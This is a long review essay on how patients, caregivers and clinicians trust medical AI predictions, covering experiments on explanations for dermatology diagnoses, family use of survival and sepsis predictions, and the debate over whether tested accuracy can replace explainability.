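Other experiments have had mixed results on whether using AI lowers patients' trust in a doctor. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (2025) found that just mentioning AI lowered trust in the doctor, and that trust was highest when the doctor explicitly rejected using it. But Kühne and colleagues describe a study in which 730 British adults were more satisfied with doctors who used a computer diagnosis aid, and more likely to recommend them. That aid suggested a test to rule out a serious disease, so the participants may have felt that the doctor was being thorough.

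How the doctor uses the AI could explain some of this disagreement. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye clinic. For one group, the doctor examined images of the retina without AI. For another, the AI highlighted features in the images and the doctor made the diagnosis. For the third, the AI also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

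Trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. People who read about the suggested diagnosis also felt more strongly that the process neglected what was particular to them. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice averaged 5.42, compared with 5.62 when the AI only highlighted features, but this difference could have been due to chance.

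A second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor looked at it together with the images, but not if the doctor had first judged the images alone. In their comments, participants worried that a mistake by the AI would bias the doctor, and some said they would trust a doctor more if the doctor had reached an independent view. Doctors who judge the images first can therefore preserve trust by telling patients that they did so, even if they don't explain how the AI works.

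In both this study and the American survey, AI reduced trust more clearly than it reduced people's willingness to follow the advice. This suggests that trust and action are less closely linked than premise 2 assumes. Patients who have some doubts about a doctor's software may still take the treatment because they trust the doctor or see no better option. However, both studies asked about imagined illnesses, and it is easier to agree to a hypothetical biopsy than to a real one.

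When patients trust a model because they trust their doctor, their trust depends little on how good the model is. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, one man explained his confidence by describing satisfactory treatment for a hernia, a knee and a shoulder. Such experience is a reasonable basis for trusting a hospital to choose its tools carefully. But it would lead a patient to trust a poor model as much as a good one, so the hospital has to check the model's quality because the patient can't.

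When patients consult an AI themselves, its diagnosis can also affect how much they trust their doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a 2026 study, people whose AI diagnosis agreed with the doctor's tended to trust the doctor more, and often took the agreement as independent confirmation. Disagreements were uncommon and seldom led people to side with the AI. A convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis is a harder problem when the patient has not yet seen a doctor.

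### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, half of them showing dark skin. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its normal accuracy.

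They randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and some saw an explanation as well:

- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, with no further explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction
- similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early image-reading language model from OpenAI.

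About half the participants judged each image on their own before they saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the suggestion disappeared.

Without AI, people were right 69.7% of the time, and with it, 75.8%. The four kinds of help changed their accuracy as follows.

| Kind of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Average over the 12 images |
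|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Change in accuracy, in percentage points.*

The two middle columns show that the kinds of help that did more good when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations made people follow the AI more often without much improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. The average gains did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the written explanations' lead of about three points may be partly due to chance. Written explanations did more harm than a bare prediction, and this difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly.

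The losses exceed the gains partly because people started with about 70% of their answers right, so they had more to lose. If they also started at 70% on each of the two sets of images, correct advice could add at most 30 points, while wrong advice could take away up to 70. On that assumption, the written explanations corrected about 44% of people's mistakes and spoiled about 30% of their right answers. A bare prediction corrected about 28% and spoiled about 21%. People therefore distinguished to some extent between right and wrong advice, but the explanations made them more likely to accept both.

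In one example, the AI had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look abnormal. Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations rarely cited signs that were absent. More often they relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, which a dermatologist might question but a lay reader probably would not.

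A separate image network made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote a case for it, so the text could be plausible without reflecting how the network reached its answer. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, people did better with poor written explanations than with poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, so the text persuaded them even when it contained little useful information. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the study, Zewe adds that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

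*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The abstract Stanford University lists gives the same numbers of lay people and physicians as the 2025 preprint. The lead author, Xuhai Xu, gave the same results for written explanations, rounded to a gain of 13% and a loss of 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

### When the explanations pay off

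Whether written explanations help lay people on average depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share p, and suppose that the effects in the table stay the same whatever p is. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is then

written explanation: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) = 34.5p − 21.1

prediction only: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p) = 23.2p − 14.6.

The two are equal when 11.3p = 6.5, or p ≈ 0.58. If the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, the explanations do better on average than a bare prediction.

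| Share of predictions that are right | Prediction only | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

An AI that barely passes this threshold, at 58%, would still lower people's accuracy by about one point, whether it gave a written explanation or a bare prediction. A written explanation improves on no help only above 61%, and a bare prediction only above 63%. Any model a company would sensibly offer the public should be well above these figures, so on average a written explanation should help people more than a bare prediction.

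An improvement in average accuracy can still leave some patients worse off. Suppose an AI is right about 950 of 1,000 images. Compared with showing only the prediction, adding the written explanations leads to about 46 more right answers on those 950 images and about three more wrong answers on the other 50. The three errors could outweigh the 46 gains if one of them is a melanoma that someone now ignores and the 46 are harmless moles that a doctor would have cleared anyway.

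The experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Half of the images showed melanoma, but most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points, accuracy on melanoma can have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly helped people recognise harmless moles, which saves them worry and a visit to the doctor but doesn't find cancers. To judge whether the explanations were worth having, we would need to know the gains and losses for melanoma alone, and to decide how many needless visits are worth one early diagnosis.

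The assumption that the effects stay fixed is also doubtful. People who use a very accurate system for months may stop checking it, so each rare mistake could do more harm than it did in the study. If a system is bad, people may start ignoring it after they notice several mistakes. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, too few for most people to learn when to distrust the system.

The findings are also uncertain because GPT-4V is an older model. A current model might detect the image network's mistakes, and could report them if its developers allowed it, but its better writing could also make wrong answers more convincing. The researchers used the first explanation GPT-4V produced for each image, and they note that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Xu argues that a good health AI should sometimes clearly warn people not to rely much on its answer. Such warnings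 would probably reduce the harm from wrong predictions if they appeared mostly on the cases the AI got wrong.

Even a correct diagnosis may leave a patient unsure what to do. Lutton (2026) reports a randomised study in which people named skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% without it. With the tool, they were also more confident, but they did not understand the next steps in their care any better.

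### Primary care physicians with the same kinds of help

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and eczema, and the AI was correct about 79% of the time. Unaided, the physicians listed the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

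Written explanations helped the physicians least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a prediction alone, though this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, none of the four kinds of help significantly changed the physicians' accuracy. The researchers conclude that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

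This is plausible, but the physicians may look more resistant than they were because they started with such low accuracy. Someone who is right in one case out of nine has little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but their score would not have changed. The lay people began at about 70%, so their scores had much more room to fall.

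Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers counted people as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

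Lay people who counted as deferential by the same measure had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The researchers infer that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. However, the measure produces some of this pattern, because less accurate people are more likely to be counted as deferential even if they ignore the AI. Suppose two people ignore it completely, and one is right half the time and the other 80% of the time. On two images that the AI gets wrong, the first has a 25% chance of getting both wrong and so counting as deferential, while the second has a 4% chance.

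The written explanations had one clear advantage for physicians. Without AI, physicians' confidence had almost nothing to do with their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.08. With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. This is useful because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. Among lay people, the written explanations had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong. Only about 38 physicians received written explanations, so their result needs repeating.

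### Who should judge first

The eye clinic participants worried that an AI's mistake would bias a doctor who saw it too early. The dermatology experiment gives this some support. Among lay people, the share who counted as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's suggestion came first, though not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of help and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four physicians.

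The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence that this prevents errors is weak, but it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, and patients trust the decision more when they know the doctor worked in that order. It takes extra time, which may matter in a busy clinic. A person using an app at home can also write down a guess first, but they have no medical training to base it on, and the app's explanation may be the only medical opinion they get that day.

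## What family caregivers need from a prediction

Family caregivers often have to decide for someone else what to do with a prediction. *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU* explains that in American intensive care, the patient or state law designates a surrogate to make medical decisions if the patient can't. Yamamoto (2025), in *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, notes that relatives who make these decisions tend to carry an emotional burden and may find it hard to choose what the patient would have wanted. A prediction can help them judge whether a treatment will work, but not whether the patient would have accepted it.

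Caregivers can also regret the decisions they make for a patient. For *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (Gong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Hangzhou enrolled 336 relatives to develop models that predict who will strongly regret their decisions six months later. Sometimes treatment depends on having a caregiver. *The foremost and greatest barrier to end-stage heart failure treatment* reports that almost 10% of patients referred for advanced heart failure treatment at one Japanese hospital had to give up on a transplant or heart pump because nobody could look after them.

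Caregivers know things that the medical record may leave out. One woman whose relative had a brain tumour kept a list of his problems on her phone, because he told the doctors he was fine when he wasn't.

### What a survival estimate means to a family

She took part in *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (Parsons, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). Glioblastoma is the most aggressive brain tumour that starts in adults, and half of patients die within 9 to 16 months even with full treatment. The researchers interviewed 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons in the United States about a model, still in development, that uses a brain scan and other health data to predict how long a patient will live and how well they will function. The interviewers told all participants that the model was 90% accurate for life expectancy.

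Seven of the 14 caregivers hoped such a model would help them understand what quality of life to expect, and six thought it would help patients decide about their care. One said the family had agreed to surgery because they thought it would give the patient another year, and would have refused if the model had predicted otherwise. But a survival estimate could have justified refusing only if it compared his prospects with and without the operation, which ordinary predictive models don't do.

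One neurosurgeon described the opposite danger. The surgeon had removed a tumour from a young man whose test results all pointed to an early death, but the man lived for more than two years. The surgeon said a model would probably have predicted that he would live three to eight months, and he would then have gone without the operation. A family that accepted such a prediction would never learn that it could have been wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues described this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in radiotherapy.

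Ten of the 15 neurosurgeons expressed concern about the model's accuracy or whether it would apply to their patients, and only one mentioned loss of hope. Seven caregivers mentioned loss of hope, and six mentioned accuracy.

A family told that a patient will probably die soon needs to know how often such predictions are wrong, and the model's accuracy alone doesn't show this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts whether patients will die within six months, and is right about 90% of those who will and 90% of those who won't. If 20 of 100 patients die in that time, the model correctly identifies 18 of them, but it also wrongly predicts death for eight of the other 80. Of the 26 families who hear that death is likely within six months, eight, or about 31%, receive a wrong prediction. A list of the factors behind the prediction would not give them that figure, and they could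 easily assume from the 90% accuracy that it was 10%.

### Someone to interpret the prediction and answer for it

The glioblastoma caregivers mostly accepted the model as long as they heard its predictions from a doctor. One would refuse to deal with an AI program alone but would welcome "a doctor translating the AI information". Two wanted surgeons to be open about how much they relied on the model. Another said that if doctors used it without telling the family and it was wrong, "then I don't trust the physicians anymore".

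One patient suggested that the surgeon should say what they thought before and after seeing the model's output. This would show the family how much the model had changed the recommendation, and they could discuss that change without knowing how the model works. The suggestion resembles the arrangement that preserved trust in the German eye clinic experiment, where the doctor judged the images first.

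Parents in rural Iran also distinguished between letting AI help and giving it responsibility. *Between Hope and Skepticism* (Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 parents of children with chronic illnesses such as diabetes, asthma and epilepsy, and with 15 local health workers. One mother was happy for AI to remind her about medicines or alert her to symptoms, but for serious choices she wanted "a real doctor who can see and understand my child's unique needs". Another said that trust "isn't just about data; it's about feeling heard".

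These parents wanted predictions mainly to help them decide whether to travel to a distant hospital. One mother said she had to sell produce or borrow money each time she took her child to the city. A false alarm would cost her family money they don't have, and failing to warn them when the child needs care could be far worse. They would need to know how often each error happens and whom to call when an alert appears.

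Caregivers also judge a tool by who runs it and who presents it to them. Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, interviewed 30 caregivers of hospice patients with dementia and nine hospice staff about many uses of AI, most of them not predictive. Interviewees had doubts about privacy, where the AI's information came from, and who ran the program. One caregiver would trust a tool that the hospice team presented, because it would have the team's "seal of approval". Some patients likewise trust a tool because they trust their doctor. In both cases, the trust is safe only if the clinicians have checked the tool carefully.

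### When parents are worried and the score is low

Explanation is especially hard when someone senses a problem that the monitors miss. *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* (Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online focus groups with 18 Dutch parents, 16 of them women, whose babies had been in intensive care. The researchers described two models, one that detects sepsis early and another that uses brain activity to predict how very premature babies will later develop. One parent recalled that instinct had been essential in identifying their baby's pneumonia, while the monitors gave no alarm.

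Suppose the ward had a predictive model as well as ordinary monitors, and the model showed a low risk of sepsis. A list of factors might show that the baby's normal temperature and heart rate had lowered the score. The list could reflect exactly how the model produced the score and still be no use to the parents, who can already see that the monitors look normal. It might even seem to address their worry, although the model had no information about what worried them.

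For an explanation to help these parents, they would have to learn from it what the score predicts, since a low risk of sepsis doesn't rule out other illnesses. They would also need to know which measurements the model used, how old those measurements were, and that the model didn't use the parents' own observations. Finally, they would need to know how often babies with low scores turn out to be ill, and who will now examine their baby.

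A low score alone isn't enough to rule out illness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 babies, 20 are becoming ill. The model flags 16 of them and 10% of the healthy babies. Parents are worried about half of the babies who are becoming ill and 5% of the healthy ones, and these proportions are the same at every score.

| Babies (invented numbers) | Becoming ill | Healthy | Share becoming ill |
|---|---|---|---|
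| All | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Low score | 4 | 882 | 0.5% |
| Low score and worried parents | 2 | 44 | 4% |

A baby with a low score and worried parents is about twice as likely to be ill as the average baby on the ward. The parents' worry outweighs the score because it adds information the model lacks. It would add less if the babies the model misses also looked well to their parents.

The Dutch study did not measure how often parents' worries prove right. People tend to remember the nights they were right better than the nights when nothing happened, so one striking story is weak evidence. A hospital could measure this by recording parents' concerns alongside the model's scores and checking which babies became ill. If the concerns helped predict illness, developers could add them to the model.

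Some of the Dutch parents feared a "tug-of-war" in which doctors would believe the computer over them. Others hoped that AI would support them when doctors thought they were "overly anxious", though it could do so only when it also predicted a problem. First-time parents especially feared losing faith in their own instincts, because they already felt safer trusting the equipment. A persuasive explanation of a wrong low score could make this worse, as persuasive explanations did for lay people judging moles.

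### Preferring not to know

The same parents welcomed warnings of sepsis, which doctors can treat, but had reservations about predictions of how their child would develop years later. One said such a prediction could create "a form of living loss", grief for something that might never happen. Another thought they might look at their child differently after hearing of a 70% chance of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Several doubted that a model could predict development accurately, because it also depends on upbringing and support. Some would prefer not to receive these predictions.

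Others in the groups wanted more certainty than they had been able to get. Staff had told one parent "over and over again" that they had no crystal ball. Another parent wanted to know the range of possible outcomes, which of them was realistic, and what the family could do. Some parents would accept a long-term prediction if it led to treatment, or if staff stayed involved afterwards to help them respond to early signs of disability.

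Glioblastoma patients and caregivers were also divided about survival predictions. One caregiver feared that a patient who expected to live two years would "stop fighting" if told it would be one. But a patient who had been very upset at her diagnosis worried that doctors were sparing her feelings, and liked the idea that a computer "takes the emotions out of it".

In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, residents said that patients must choose whether to hear how long they have left. That rule is harder to apply when a patient and a caregiver want different things. A wife may want an estimate so that she can arrange time off work, while her sick husband doesn't want to hear one. A doctor can ask each of them beforehand what they want to know, and talk to them separately if the patient agrees. A relative who has to consent to surgery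 is less free to decline a prediction, because it is hard to decide on an operation without some idea of what it is likely to achieve. A newborn can't choose at all, and Schuitmaker and colleagues point to the argument that children have a right to an open future.

Family caregivers need control over when a prediction appears, because explaining it better would not help someone who would rather not have heard it. Three of the neurosurgeons Parsons and colleagues interviewed warned that complex results could confuse families who saw them without expert guidance, for instance on a patient website. A family that opens a test result there may see a survival estimate before anyone has asked whether they want it.

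### Whether caregivers ask how the model works

Caregivers in these studies said little about how the model worked. In the glioblastoma interviews, a neurosurgeon wanted to know why the model had made a recommendation, particularly if it differed from the surgeon's own plan. One patient wanted to understand what went into the surgeon's recommendation. The interviewers also asked what families should know about the model, but Parsons and colleagues are saving those answers for later papers, so some caregivers may have asked for more explanation.

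Most of the Dutch parents wanted to know whether staff were using AI, what to expect from it and what it had predicted. Their main requests did not include an explanation of its reasoning, but the researchers had already described in simple terms how the two models worked, which may have satisfied some of the parents' curiosity. In their Iranian study, Shamsi and colleagues recommend explainable outputs, but the parents they quote on trust spoke about doctors' responsibility and attention. A nurse in that study, however, expected that staff would have to "explain every AI decision to worried families".

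Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023) examined the question most directly in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*. They interviewed people about a planned calculator that would predict survival with a left ventricular assist device, a pump that supports a failing heart. Neither patients nor physicians said they needed to understand the calculations, but many wanted to know which factors mattered most and whether the data came from relevant patients. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues call this "source explainability", as distinct from explaining how the algorithm works.

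Knowing what information a model used could be especially useful to caregivers. One heart patient objected that many risk assessments leave out diabetes and exercise. A daughter who knows that her father has stopped eating could similarly ask whether the model has that information. She needs a list of what went into the prediction more than she needs the weight given to each item.

However, the heart pump study can't show that caregivers want this. It included only two caregivers, and the researchers left them out of the analysis as too few to support conclusions. That left 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators. Patients' answers are a poor substitute for caregivers', even within one family. *The Dynamic Nature of Caregiving in Advanced Heart Failure*, a review, describes interviews with ten pairs of heart pump patients and caregivers, in which patients and caregivers differed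 from each other in their views of uncertainty and the end of life.

The other studies do support a narrower version of premise 3. Caregivers want reasons before they agree to a treatment, but mostly the doctor's reasons, and they want some idea of how much to trust the prediction. This evidence comes from small groups of people who chose to take part. The Dutch parents were recruited through a patient organisation, and all 27 patients and caregivers in the glioblastoma study were white. Nearly everyone was also discussing a tool they had never used. A mother who has never seen a risk score for her child may not think to ask where it came from until she sees one that differs from her own judgment.

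A PubMed search found no experiments that gave caregivers predictions with and without explanations, and only such an experiment could show whether explanations change what caregivers decide. The closest result was *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, in which 376 adults imagined choosing a care home with companion robots for their parents. The researchers told some of them that the robots had learned from real care workers, but no one received a prediction about a parent's health. A more useful experiment would give relatives the same risk score with a list of the factors behind it, with a plain explanation of what the score means and how often it is wrong, or with neither. Some of the scores would be wrong, and the researchers would record whether relatives who had noticed something the model missed still told the doctor.

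## Whether tested accuracy can take the place of explanation

Some writers on medical AI argue that a well-tested model can deserve trust even if it doesn't explain its predictions. If they are right, Premise 3 might describe how some people feel about unexplained predictions, but it would not reliably show which models they should trust. These writers add that patients can die if hospitals insist on explanations and choose less accurate models as a result.

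In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and found neither a consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable nor a trend towards one. They name a figurehead for each side: Luciano Floridi, who wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, and Alex John London, who puts accuracy first.

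### The argument from ordinary medicine

London, a philosopher, set out his argument in 2019. It has four steps:

- Doctors already rely on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands.
- They are right to do so because of tests, which are often more reliable than medical theory.
- Tests can justify using an unexplained model in the same way.
- A less accurate model misses more disease and causes more needless tests, so choosing one because it is easier to understand harms patients.

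The first step in London's argument is hard to dispute. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reject his conclusion in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* but find his examples powerful. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Blackman and Veerapen add an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

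There is also good evidence that plausible explanations can easily mislead experts, though it comes from explanations of the body rather than of a model. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Doctors also had sensible reasons to give certain heart patients drugs against irregular rhythms, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular rhythms.

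The third step depends on what the tests measure. A drug trial compares the outcomes of patients who receive the drug with those of patients who don't. Most tests of predictive models compare predictions with past records, so an area under the curve of 0.89 is not equivalent to a successful drug trial. London accepts this and wants trials that measure outcomes important to patients. He would also restrict each model to the decisions for which researchers have tested it.

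Applying the same rule to the asthma case, he argues that the model was right about the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. That is fair, but a test of that decision could easily miss the danger. Suppose, with the invented death rates used earlier, that a trial assigns 1,000 pneumonia patients to usual care and 1,000 to the rule that sends low-risk patients home. Each group includes 100 patients with asthma. About 104 patients would die under usual care and 119 under the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers would probably find the harm only if they looked separately at the patients the rule had sent home, of whom 20 in 100 would die instead of five.

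The pneumonia team found the problem by reading a rule, before any patient was at risk. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) recommend using explanations this way, to discard implausible models before a trial begins. They also call the choice between thorough testing and explanation a false one, since a hospital can ask for both.

London's fourth step explains why a model might not be both accurate and readable. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. At the University of Michigan's rate of sepsis, a readable score that caught 58% of cases instead of 60% would miss about eight more patients in every 10,000 encounters.

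Blackman and Veerapen think that some cost is unavoidable in principle. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so

accuracy of the best explainable model ≤ accuracy of the best model of any kind.

This is true by definition, but no developer can search through all possible models or has unlimited data. When data are limited, a restricted type of model can predict new patients better than a more flexible one. In the comparisons on medical records described earlier, the area under the curve for readable models ranged from slightly higher than for black boxes to a few hundredths lower. A hospital therefore has to find out how much accuracy a readable model would lose on each task, as Rudin recommends, and on some tasks it may lose none.

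### Reliability as a ground for trust

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they rely on intuition. Explanations can still be useful across many cases. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

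Babic and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact give users a false impression that they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But items in a health record have clear meanings, so a doctor who sees that a prediction used the patient's glucose and weight can consider whether that makes sense.

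The reply is right about one kind of error, since a doctor who sees that a high glucose value raised the score can check whether the value belongs to this patient. But people could not work out why asthma lowered the predicted risk just from knowing what "asthma" means. The experiments with wrong advice also support Ghassemi's position, because explanations seldom helped clinicians recognise that the advice was wrong.

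Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why testing can justify trust. A doctor may believe a result, they argue, if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this computational reliabilism. A doctor could accept a chemotherapy dose from an opaque program, for example, if there was good evidence that the program was reliable. The evidence can come from four sources:

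- comparing the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- checking whether the results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model
- the record of similar programs that have succeeded or failed
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box only moves the problem, because the user then needs a reason to believe the program that produces the explanation, which may be just as opaque. This is a serious objection to heat maps and other post-hoc explanations. It is much weaker against a point score that a nurse can add up, because there is no second program. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

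They also argue that a reliable prediction gives a doctor reason to believe it, but the doctor still has to decide what to do. Their example is a model that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first.

A simple calculation shows how they can disagree without doubting the model. Let p be the baby's risk of infection, D the harm of delaying treatment for an infected baby, and S the harm of giving a healthy one antibiotics. Treating at once is better when

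p × D > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (D + S).

A doctor who thinks delay is nine times as harmful as needless antibiotics should treat at any risk above 10%, while one who thinks it is four times as harmful should treat above 20%. If the model estimates a baby's risk at 15%, the first doctor treats and the second waits. The doctors and parents need to discuss the two harms, because neither an explanation of how the model arrived at 15% nor further proof that 15% is right would settle whether to treat.

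### Moving a model to another hospital

The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model is used in a new place. A drug that works in a trial often, though not always, works similarly elsewhere, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, differed between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen.

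These failures are a reason not to rely on tests done elsewhere, but they do little to support the case for explanation. Explaining how the model graded clear photographs would not have solved the problem in Thailand, where staff needed better lighting. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their X-ray networks to new hospitals, the heat maps were worse at exposing false findings than a simple measure of confidence. Blackman and Veerapen point out that an explainable model can also perform badly in a new setting, and that its explanation may still seem rational when its prediction is wrong.

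The more direct remedy is for each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Suppose that a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases a model catches, and expects about 60%. To estimate this to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 patients with sepsis.

If 4.1% of encounters involve sepsis, a local test would need about 2,250 encounters, which a large hospital can collect in a few weeks. Reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of patients, such as people with a particular transplant, would take about 225,000 encounters. A local test can therefore show whether a model works for most patients and still miss a failure in a small group, so doctors have to watch for patients who don't fit the model.

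### When a less accurate model might help more

Hatherley and colleagues object that London is too quick to infer that accurate models will benefit patients. A prediction changes a patient's care only through the people who respond to it, and they may ignore or misread a good model. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice that would improve their decisions. This aversion is more common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

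A less accurate model could therefore do more good if doctors used it more. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 70% of cases, a black box in 90% and a readable model in 86%. If doctors follow a model in some share of cases, regardless of whether it is right, then

doctors' accuracy = 70% + share followed × (model's accuracy − 70%).

Doctors who followed the black box 60% of the time would be right in 82% of cases, and those who followed the readable model 80% of the time would be right in 82.8%. In this example, doctors would be right more often with the readable model if they followed it more than 1.25 times as often as they would follow the black box.

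Experiments give little reason to expect such a large difference. In the fetal age study, explanations raised the weight that clinicians gave to the model's advice from 0.65 to 0.71, or about 9%, and even this increase could have been due to chance. If explanations raised the share followed in the invented example by 9%, the readable model would have to be right at least 88.3% of the time to match the black box, which is less than two points below the black box's accuracy. The readable model could be less accurate than that if its explanations helped doctors to reject wrong predictions, but few experiments have found that they do.

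Hospitals can also get people to use a model without explaining it, as Duke showed when it put an unexplained one into routine use. Hatherley and colleagues argue that if enough people prefer readable models, even irrationally, designers have a reason to build them. That may be true in the short run, but a hospital could also try to change the preference by showing its staff the model's results on their own patients.

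They also argue that some doctors don't need much accuracy. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For the second group, knowing why the AI marked an area could matter more than a few extra false alarms. Missed areas are a more serious problem, because a pathologist who relies on the marks may never look there.

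Hatherley and colleagues are right that better accuracy on past records doesn't prove that patients will do better, and better explanations don't prove it either. A hospital choosing between an accurate black box and a readable model would need to try both and compare what happened to patients.

### The patient whom the model does not fit

Even a well-tested model will be used on patients unlike those in the tests. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations let users notice and report such cases, which could reveal a fault that affects many patients. For example, a doctor might see that a model treated as harmless a laboratory result that the doctor finds worrying.

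That would be a good reason to doubt the prediction, and a score alone would not have provided it. But many misfits occur because the model lacked relevant information. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that assesses from images alone whether an ovarian cyst looks malignant. It does not use the patient's age, menopausal status or family history, and a heat map of the cyst would not show any of these. A doctor needs to know what information the model uses and which patients' data it was trained on.

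Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues consider this information almost always essential, but they think an explanation of the algorithm is neither fully necessary nor sufficient. In their example, a skin cancer model works well only with good photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard its answer for a blurred photograph without understanding the mathematics. Blackman and Veerapen similarly suggest that doctors compare each patient with the people in the training data, much as they would with the participants in a drug trial.

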